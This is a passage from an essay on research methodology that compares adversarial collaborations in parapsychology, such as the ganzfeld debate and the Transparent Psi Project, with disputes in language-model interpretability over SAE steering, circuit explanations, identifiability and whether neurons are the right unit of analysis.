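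By the early 1980s researchers had reported 42 such experiments and claimed success in more than half. In 1985 the *Journal of Parapsychology* published two opposing analyses of them, one by Ray Hyman, a psychologist and critic of the field, and one by Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist who had helped develop the method.

Hyman argued that researchers had given themselves too many ways to succeed. Some counted direct hits, some counted how often the receiver ranked the right picture in the top two, and others added up the ranks the receiver gave it. He also looked for twelve types of flaw, from statistical errors to sensory leakage, and found at least one in every experiment.

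Honorton replied by applying a single measure, direct hits, to the 28 experiments that had reported it. Twelve were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance should have produced one or two. The average result equalled a hit rate of about 35 per cent, and the odds against chance were more than a billion to one. He calculated that it would take 423 unreported failures to cancel the result. The psychologist Susan Blackmore had searched for unreported ganzfeld studies and found 19 that were complete and could be analysed. Of the 14 whose methods she considered adequate, five had significant results.

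The two men also disagreed about whether flawed experiments had better results. Hyman found that experiments with poor randomisation, feedback or documentation did, but he found no such link for sensory leakage or multiple analysis. Honorton found no significant link at all. The answer depended on which flaws they counted, how serious they considered each one, and how they rated particular experiments. Both knew the literature well, so neither could rate the experiments without knowing the results.

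### What Hyman and Honorton agreed

Hyman and Honorton met at a parapsychology conference in 1986. The journal had planned another round of their debate, and one had already submitted his reply while the other was preparing a rejoinder. Over lunch they found they agreed on more than their articles suggested, and decided to write a joint statement instead. They published the fourth draft as *A Joint Communiqué* (1986, reprinted in 2018).

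Hyman accepted that selective reporting and multiple analysis could not reasonably explain the overall result, and that several different investigators had produced it. Honorton accepted that the experiments had fallen short of ideal standards in randomisation, statistics, documentation and protection against leakage. They still disagreed about how far the results supported psi, and left the verdict to future experiments by a wider range of people under stricter rules. Hyman and Honorton then set out those rules:

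- Someone who takes no other part in the experiment draws a set of four pictures at random and leaves a copy for judging. Only then does this person draw the target, so nobody can mark the judging set.
- Everyone who knows the target stays away from the receiver and the receiver's experimenter until the judging is over.
- The report states who chose the targets, what source of random numbers they used and how they drew from it.
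- The researchers name every confirmatory test in advance, and say whether the experiment is confirmatory at all.
- They report null results, and give each session's target and response so that others can pool the data.

Hyman also wanted researchers to compare each receiver's choice with the target from another receiver's session. Parapsychologists had used this sham control in the early card-guessing experiments.

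Honorton showed that following the rule about multiple tests need not make significance much harder to reach. In an experiment with 20 sessions, nine direct hits are significant (p = .041). A researcher who declares beforehand that she will use both direct hits and the sum of ranks, with a Bonferroni correction, needs ten hits or a correspondingly better sum of ranks.

The communiqué was not a full adversarial collaboration because it did not involve a joint experiment. It stated that if a variety of investigators kept getting significant results under these rules, they would have demonstrated a genuine anomaly, but it did not specify how many experiments this would take, how large each should be, or what would count as failure.

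The size of the experiments was important. In an experiment with 40 sessions, a significant result takes 16 hits. If the true hit rate were 30 per cent, researchers would reach 16 only about one time in nine, so a believer could reasonably dismiss almost any single failure. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent hit rate, they would need

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} + 1.282\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}}{0.30 - 0.25}\right)^2 \approx 676$$

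sessions, far more than laboratories usually ran. Hyman and Honorton did suggest a large replication series, sponsored by a neutral body such as the US National Science Foundation, with rules based on advice from both sides. They thought it was probably not feasible.

### Thirty years of hit rates

Honorton's laboratory had meanwhile automated the procedure. A computer chose a still picture or short video clip as the target, showed it to the sender and recorded the receiver's judgement. In 1994 Bem and Honorton published the results in *Psychological Bulletin*, a leading mainstream journal, and wrote that the experiments met the communiqué's standards. In the main analysis, receivers were right in 106 of 329 sessions, or 32 per cent (p = .002).

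Hyman agreed that the methods were better but noticed that receivers did well only on targets that had appeared in earlier sessions, and scored near chance on targets used for the first time. There is no reason to expect this from telepathy, but a leak that grew as targets were reused might produce it. However, Hyman found the pattern by searching the data, so it may have been luck.

In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman collected 30 experiments begun after the communiqué. The hit rate was about 27 per cent, and the average effect was not significant. Two years later, Bem, John Palmer and Richard Broughton added ten newer experiments, which raised the rate to 30 per cent and made the result significant. They argued that some experiments had differed too much from the usual procedure, for example by using music as the target. Raters who did not know the results scored how closely each experiment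 followed the standard method. The more standard ones had a hit rate of 31 per cent, and the others 24 per cent. In 2010 Lance Storm, Patrizio Tressoldi and Lorenzo Di Risio reported a hit rate of 32 per cent for 29 experiments from 1997 to 2008, and Hyman again replied that pooling such studies could not establish psi.

| Collection | Experiments | Hit rate (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honorton, 1985 | 28 | about 35% |
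| Bem and Honorton, 1994 | 10 | 32% |
| Milton and Wiseman, 1999 | 30 | about 27% |
| Bem, Palmer and Broughton, 2001 | 40 | 30% |
| Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio, 2010 | 29 | 32% |

The raters didn't know the experiments' results, which protected their scores from bias. But Bem and his colleagues decided to divide the experiments this way after seeing Milton and Wiseman's null result, so that decision was not protected. If the communiqué had defined a standard experiment, nobody could have had this argument in 2001.

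The agreement let critics and parapsychologists work from the same list of faults, and critics had less reason to claim that nobody had told them what the experimenters did. But a hit rate of about 30 per cent is compatible with a small psychic effect, small information leaks in some laboratories, or unreported failures. The communiqué covered how to run an experiment but not how to decide between these explanations.

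### One laboratory, two experimenters

Wiseman, a sceptic, and the parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz ran experiments together on whether people can sense that someone is staring at them. The participant sat alone in a room while a device measured the electrical activity of the skin, which changes with anxiety. The experimenter stared at the participant through a video link at random times. Schlitz had found a response in her earlier experiments and Wiseman had not.

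Schlitz and Wiseman agreed on every detail of their joint study, published in 1997, and used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure. Scott Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex that they divided the participants at random. Each experimenter greeted their own participants, gave the instructions and did the staring. Schlitz found an effect and Wiseman found none.

Alexander calls Schlitz's evidence strong, but her p-value was only .04, which means that her result was about 2.05 standard errors from zero. Suppose Wiseman's result was exactly zero and equally precise. The difference between them would then be

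$$\frac{2.05}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.45$$

standard errors, and luck would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. Alexander also mentions a list of ten other studies in which the result depended on the experimenter, though he suspects that studies without such a difference were less likely to be published.

Their joint design ruled out better equipment or a laxer procedure in one laboratory as explanations for the difference. The remaining explanations were luck, the way each of them treated people, cheating, and a psychic influence that Schlitz had and Wiseman lacked. According to Alexander, each raised the possibility that the other had tampered with the computer.

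A second joint study had a similar split. In the third, published in 2006 with Caroline Watt and Dean Radin, they separated the roles of greeting the participant and staring to find out which mattered. This time neither of them found an effect. Luck now seems the best explanation for the earlier split, but the collaborators still offered competing interpretations of the result, even though they had agreed on the procedure.

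### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe the project that Gelman had declined to join, a replication of Bem's experiment with the two curtains. They drafted a plan and then invited participants in the debate over Bem's work to revise the plan. Of the panel's 29 members, 15 favoured the psychic interpretation of Bem's results and 14 opposed it. After two rounds of review, the members agreed that the method was sound and that nobody could manipulate the outcome through questionable research practices.

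Believers and sceptics start from very different views of how likely psi is, and might also distrust each other's statistics. Kekecs and colleagues therefore planned four tests. Three of them used the Bayes factor

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}$$

and differed in how large they assumed a real effect would be. One assumed roughly what Bem had found. Each of the three would support "no effect" if the factor exceeded 25, and "effect" if it fell below 1/25. The fourth test used a confidence interval for the hit rate. It would support "no effect" if the whole interval lay below 51 per cent, and "effect" if the whole interval lay above 50 per cent. The project would reach a conclusion only if all four tests agreed.

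The plan allowed the team to check the results at five fixed points, starting at 37,836 erotic trials, and to stop early only if the four tests agreed. If the tests still disagreed after 136,080 trials, the team would report an inconclusive result. The team had written a conclusion and matching abstract for each possible outcome before collecting any data.

The team also tried to prevent accusations like those between Wiseman and Schlitz. The software ran on a central server and sent each result directly to a public archive, where anyone could follow the experiment almost as it happened. Experimenters had to film a practice session and could not begin until the lead researchers approved it. Outside auditors checked the software, the data and the training, and reported no serious threat to the findings.

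Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89 per cent of the erotic trials (interval 49.11 to 50.67 per cent), compared with 53.07 per cent in Bem's experiment. All four statistical tests supported "no effect" at the first analysis, so the team stopped collecting data.

The laboratory leaders scored below 5 on average on a questionnaire about paranormal belief that ran from 0 to 36, so a believer might object that most of the experimenters were sceptics, whose attitude could suppress the effect. But Tressoldi, a co-author of Bem's meta-analysis, scored 23, and the laboratory he led tested 291 people. The panel had also discussed the influence of experimenters before approving the plan.

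The agreement covered only whether Bem's first experiment reveals an effect of about the size he reported when nobody can depart from the protocol, and the project settled that question. In simulations, the plan nearly always detected a true hit rate of 51 per cent, but when the true rate was 50.2 per cent, it wrongly supported "no effect" more than half the time. Kekecs and colleagues also say that one replication cannot decide what to make of the whole literature on psi.

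### Can SAEs steer a language model?

Interpretability researchers usually argue through a series of papers, as Makelov's team and the developers of DAS did over patching. Another such dispute is about steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. The usual method is to add a multiple of the concept's direction $w$ to the activations at every token:

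$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested from a public list of SAE latents and their automatically written labels. Each method then had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it answered an unrelated request. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for how well they included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean

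$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model babble about bridges.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

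The difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. The researcher averages the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not. Unlike an SAE, the method needs labelled examples, but it still performed better and used much less compute.

Wu, Arora and colleagues partly blamed the labels, because automatic labelling often picks out particular words and misses more abstract meanings. When they chose latents using labelled examples, the SAE's score for detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where guessing scores 0.5, but its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that reliably responds to a concept may therefore do little to make the model produce it.

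In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation. They found that most latents either respond to a concept in the input or influence the output, and few do both. They gave each latent an output score, which estimates its influence on what the model writes, and removed latents with low scores. At one layer of the larger model, SAEs then beat the other methods that change activations, and at another they reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score. Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether the concepts whose latents were removed still counted towards the SAEs' average, because a method can raise its average by skipping the concepts it handles badly.

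### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders* can *outperform simple baselines*. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents active mainly on posts with a particular tag, and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered far better than those in *AxBench*. On several forums they scored about as well as LoRA had, but prompting remained better.

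The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, which tested it on a different and probably harder set of concepts. Prompting did clearly better when they reran it on their own tags, and they suggest that the simpler labels may have helped. LoRA might have improved as well. They also selected the best matches between latents and tags, while *AxBench* sampled its concepts without checking whether the SAE had a good latent for them.

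The two papers even contradict each other about what *AxBench* did. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one steering strength for all latents, and they count choosing a strength for each latent as an improvement. Wu, Arora and colleagues say they chose the best strength for each concept. An email between the teams could have cleared this up before publication.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies tested different questions. *AxBench* tested whether a user could steer the model well by picking a latent from its published label, and found that they could not. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for any latents in an SAE that steer well, and found some. How to find them is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of taking the latents with the highest statistical scores does not reliably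 find the best ones for steering.

### Two partly right explanations

Sometimes a third team resolves a dispute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) discusses two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same small networks. The networks had learned to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. One such group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another.

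Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks instead use cosets, which are certain equal-sized blocks of the group, such as the block of 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of learned vectors, a structure both earlier papers had overlooked. This connects the matrices that the first team had noticed to the blocks that the second team had noticed, because the rearrangements that carry one given vector to another form a coset.

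They also compared the explanations by turning each one into a program that uses it to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The limit must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation gives a useless limit such as zero. A good explanation should give a limit close to the true accuracy, and should do it faster than trying every input. For the group of 120 rearrangements, the program based on the new explanation ran three times faster than checking every input and proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The team could not get any useful limit from the earlier explanations alone.

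Lan and colleagues attribute the original conflict to inconsistent methods that made the two accounts impossible to compare. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues put more weight on the structure that both accounts had missed. Either way, opponents could have agreed on a criterion like the proof test at the start, because neither side can pass it with a more persuasive story. The test is practical only for small networks so far, and more than half of the networks failed to reach the 95 per cent guarantee.

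### Continuous collaborative reviewing

Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing a paper after publication. Much of the useful criticism in interpretability appears in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers are unlikely to find it. For example, one researcher retested the "Mary and John" circuit with a stricter method and reported in a comment that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for posting such results, along with failed replications and unfinished experiments.

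The platform would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone showed that a metric was faulty, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. Users would also propose and debate guidelines, such as running every method on a random network, and revise them as evidence came in. AI agents could help trace the links and rerun code, while people checked their work.

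Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform needs users it does not yet have. Checking other people's work brings little prestige, so they suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

Such a platform would probably have exposed the confusion over steering strengths within days. But it collects objections mostly after the results are known, and it doesn't require critics to say what evidence would change their minds. This makes it closer to the ganzfeld debate than to the Transparent Psi Project. It could still be a good place to find an opponent and publish a joint plan.

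### What a joint test of steering would have to fix

None of these interpretability disputes seems to have led to an experiment that both sides designed. If anyone has run a full adversarial collaboration in interpretability, it is not well known. The steering dispute would be a good place to start, because the two sides' methods are public and differ in identifiable ways. The last column of the table gives one possible compromise.

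| Choice | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per layer, from published latent labels | 50 best matches between latents and forum tags | 400 new concepts, which a third party draws at random from a list both sides accept |
| Finding the latent | Published label, or best detector on 144 examples | Best match to tagged posts, then a filter for influence on the output | Published label in one arm, and the SAE side's preferred method in the other |
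| Labelled data | 144 examples per concept | Forum posts, with at least 50 for each tag | The same 144 examples for every method that uses labels |
| Layers of the larger Gemma model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 | Each side names one, and every method uses both |
| Steering strength | Best of 14 for each concept | Best of 20 for each latent | Best of the same 20, chosen on requests that do not count towards the score |
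| Judge | A language model | A language model | The same model, plus people who rate a sample without knowing the method |

Every method would have to attempt all 400 concepts, scoring zero on any for which it could not find a suitable latent. The SAE side could develop its method on the old concepts for as long as it liked. Both sides would then hand over their code to the third party, who would draw the new concepts and run everything.

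They would also have to agree how large a difference matters. Suppose they choose 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 2, and the gap between two methods varies from concept to concept with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 concepts, the standard error of the average gap is $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. If the true average gap is zero, its 95 per cent interval will lie entirely within 0.1 of zero about 96 per cent of the time, so the test could support a claim that the methods are equally good as well as a claim that they differ.

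Before the third party draws the concepts, both sides would sign a list of conclusions, with the difference in means as the simple baseline:

- If latents chosen by the SAE side match or beat the baseline but latents chosen by published label do not, the SAE contains good steering directions and the labels are at fault.
- If both lose by at least 0.1, SAEs are a poor way to steer this model, even with labelled data.
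- If both match or beat the baseline, the result in *AxBench* does not extend to the new concepts.
- If an interval is too wide to decide, the third party draws another 400 concepts, once.

A sceptic might add an SAE with a frozen random decoder as a sham control. If this control steered the model as well as the trained SAE did, the learned directions would not explain the trained SAE's success.

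Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm a latent's true label. As with patching, however, a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it, so the two sides would have to leave this claim out or design a separate test for it.

The test would be quick by the standards of psychology, and negotiating the plan would probably take longer than running the experiment. Data collection for the Transparent Psi Project took more than two years, while Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most forums within a day on a single machine.

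## When several explanations fit equally well

Suppose the two sides in the steering dispute ran their joint test as planned, and a latent labelled "baseball" made the model write about baseball. Both views predict that result, so the two sides could accept it and still disagree about whether the model normally uses that direction to represent baseball. Blinding, preregistration and a sceptical partner would not settle the disagreement, because even properly gathered evidence would fit more than one explanation here, as the ganzfeld hit rates do.

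What is missing here is identifiability, the property that the available evidence singles out one explanation. In statistics, each possible value of an unknown $\theta$ gives a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the data that one might observe. The model is identifiable if

$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

If two bags weigh 10 kilograms together, that total doesn't show whether they weigh 4 and 6 or 5 and 5. Weighing them together again only makes the total more precise, but weighing one bag alone shows how much each weighs.

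### Two pathways to one answer

Imagine a network whose input $x$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $a$ and $b$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher claims that the output copies $a$, another that it copies $b$, and a third that either component is enough to make the output 1. The table shows what happens when $x = 1$.

| Experiment | Actual output | "It copies $a$" | "It copies $b$" | "Either is enough" |
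|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check that the output is preserved. A researcher who believes in $a$ switches off $b$, one who believes in $b$ switches off $a$, and both claims pass. Each claim fails only in the experiment that the other researcher would run, so an opponent would be useful here in a way that repeating one's own experiment on a million inputs would not.

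*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general definition. Researchers choose which questions $q$ to ask about the network and how much weight $\mu$ to give each one, which explanations $e$ to allow, and how to score an error $D$. The loss of an explanation is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\right]$$

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest loss, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. If the only experiment in the example is to change nothing, all three explanations have a loss of zero. If all four experiments count equally, the first two have a loss of 1/4 and the third still has zero. So identifiability depends on the experiments and the candidate explanations as well as the network.

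Brains have redundant pathways too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for that movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other, so someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that it didn't matter.

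### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations pass the field's usual tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

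They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that each circuit's neurons could stand for. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings.

A single neuron's activity can be consistent with two explanations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1.3 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.2 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who sets the cutoff at 1 will call it an AND gate.

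Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. They judged each match by its interchange intervention accuracy. To measure this, a researcher sets an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, makes the corresponding patch in the network, and counts how often the algorithm and the network then give the same output. The team tested only two of the 56 candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

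No network had only one explanation, and larger networks had more. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so a single spare connection can make one circuit count as two. They also tested circuits by running them alone, and the example with $a$ and $b$ shows that redundancy increases the number of circuits that pass this test. Finally, XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail.

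A language model has to do far more than a small network, so fewer explanations might fit its behavior. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show that it does. The two equally accurate circuits in Llama that shared only three connections suggest that the problem remains. In the small networks, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

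### An algorithm for any network

More experiments would eliminate many of these explanations, as long as the explanations cannot be adjusted to fit the new results. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that can be adjusted in this way.

Researchers who use causal abstraction claim that a network carries out an algorithm if changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching changes in the network. The match depends on a reversible function $\varphi$ that recodes the activations $h$ into two parts. One part, $u$, supposedly holds the algorithm's variable, and $r$ is the remainder. Patching from input A into input B then gives

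$$\varphi(h) = (u, r), \qquad h_B^{\text{patched}} = \varphi^{-1}(u_A, r_B)$$

In distributed alignment search, $\varphi$ only rotates the activations, which assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task will match any network that meets five conditions:

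1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because $\varphi$ can act as a giant lookup table. Under the second condition, each input produces different activations, so $\varphi$ can identify the input, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and write it into $u$. After a patch, $u_A$ and $r_B$ usually form a combination that no real input produces. The table can map this combination to activations that give the answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The fifth condition covers patches in which the new value equals the old one,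 where the network must already give the right answer because the patch changes nothing.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem experimentally in networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they do not solve the task. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, an algorithm that records the order of the names, and a small neural network as $\varphi$. The match was perfect for Pythia models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer $\varphi$, the match was nearly perfect for Pythia-410M throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

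Two safeguards catch this extreme case. The first is a sham control, which here is the random network. A perfect score on it shows that the method would have found the algorithm in any network. The second is to test on sentences with names that $\varphi$ did not see in training. The match failed on those sentences, as one would expect of a lookup table.

The result is less damaging to ordinary distributed alignment search. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that the straight-line assumption is good here, though they acknowledge that they cannot formalize this intuition. Researchers who drop the assumption have to decide how complicated $\varphi$ may be, and there is no accepted rule for setting that limit.

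### SAEs from different seeds

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary for the same network. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual latents are unstable across independently trained SAEs, but the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

Two SAEs can learn different latents that span the same space. Suppose an SAE trained with one seed has latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an SAE trained with another seed has them along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. Both pairs span the same plane, but no latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a latent in the other. A researcher could reproduce the claim that information about law lies in this plane, but the claim that one particular latent means "legal language" would depend on the seed.

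Stable subspaces are interesting only if they are small, because an SAE with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions can span the whole space whatever its seed. Even a small subspace might recur just because the activations vary most there. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that finding a feature again in another run does not confirm what it means.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) discuss a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. This is unsurprising, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. It is more troubling that many latents in the larger SAE could be broken down into combinations of simpler ones. If "legal language" splits into "contract" and "formal", it is unclear which of the three is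 the feature.

### Are neurons the right unit after all?

Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron activates for several apparently unrelated things. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is one possible explanation. A network with no more features than neurons could also have polysemantic neurons if its features don't align with individual neurons.

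In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread them. He attributed most of the apparent mixing to neurons that extend their original job to related cases. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues at the company Goodfire treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. They estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs.

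Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. Apophenia could easily inflate it too. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He may be right, but people can find some resemblance between almost any two sets of pictures. As a sham control, judges could look for a single job in real neurons and in fakes that combine the activity of two unrelated neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found one in most of the fakes, the 90 per cent would mean little. Watching a neuron grow during training, as Cammarata did with "do it yourself", gives better evidence than noticing a resemblance afterwards.

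*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, has since reported more specific measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but random text makes this an easy test. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

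*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's computation instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated topics, but it adds the same name in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

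This result contradicts the older view less than it first appears to. Shone and Dunlap accept that a neuron can be active on unrelated inputs, and their 1 per cent figure refers to what it contributes at one moment. The claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts can therefore be true of their inputs and mostly false of their outputs. If the two sides had defined the claim beforehand, this part of the dispute might not have arisen.

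Critics have replied with their own measurements. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts. The critics plan to test the 90 per cent estimate but have not yet done so.

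*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the main directions in which activations vary. This may not hold for newer networks. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of another early image model, but after changes to the model's architecture, he judged at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

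*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions. Christopher Potts, one of the developers of distributed alignment search, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, thinks nobody can yet explain even 0.01 per cent of what happens inside top models.

None of these measurements singles out the neuron as the right unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the MLP layers are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, so researchers need some other reason to choose between them. One reason to choose neurons is that the network computes each neuron's activation separately, which makes neurons real steps in its computation, while an arbitrary direction need not be one. Neurons are also convenient, because nobody has to train a second model whose latents change with the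 seed. Both are good reasons to try neurons first, but a network might still organise its concepts across groups of neurons.

### Stating the assumptions

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually explain why their data can support the claim. They might say, for example, that the people who received a subsidy were otherwise similar to those who did not. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they justify it. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions and give the evidence for each. They would test each important assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. They would also explain what remains of their conclusions if an assumption is false.

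Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind Wang and colleagues' circuit: the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, patching does not open a pathway that is normally dormant, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later showed how the second assumption can fail.

None of the ten well-known papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Most reported a score, such as how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, without explaining why a high score would point to the proposed mechanism rather than another. The ten papers were not a random sample. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, which were unlikely to reveal any.

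Lin and Liu are also a little hard on Wang and colleagues, who tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest test. But a numbered list would have made it easier to raise the point about dormant pathways before publication.

One objection is that authors will copy the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate, but that requires reviewers who care. Another objection is that much interpretability work is engineering, and they reply that such papers can avoid causal language. Disclosing assumptions helps critics see what to test, though it does not make a claim identifiable. In the example with two pathways, the first researcher would have had to write "this assumes that no other component can produce the output", and somebody would probably have thought of switching off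 $a$.

### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

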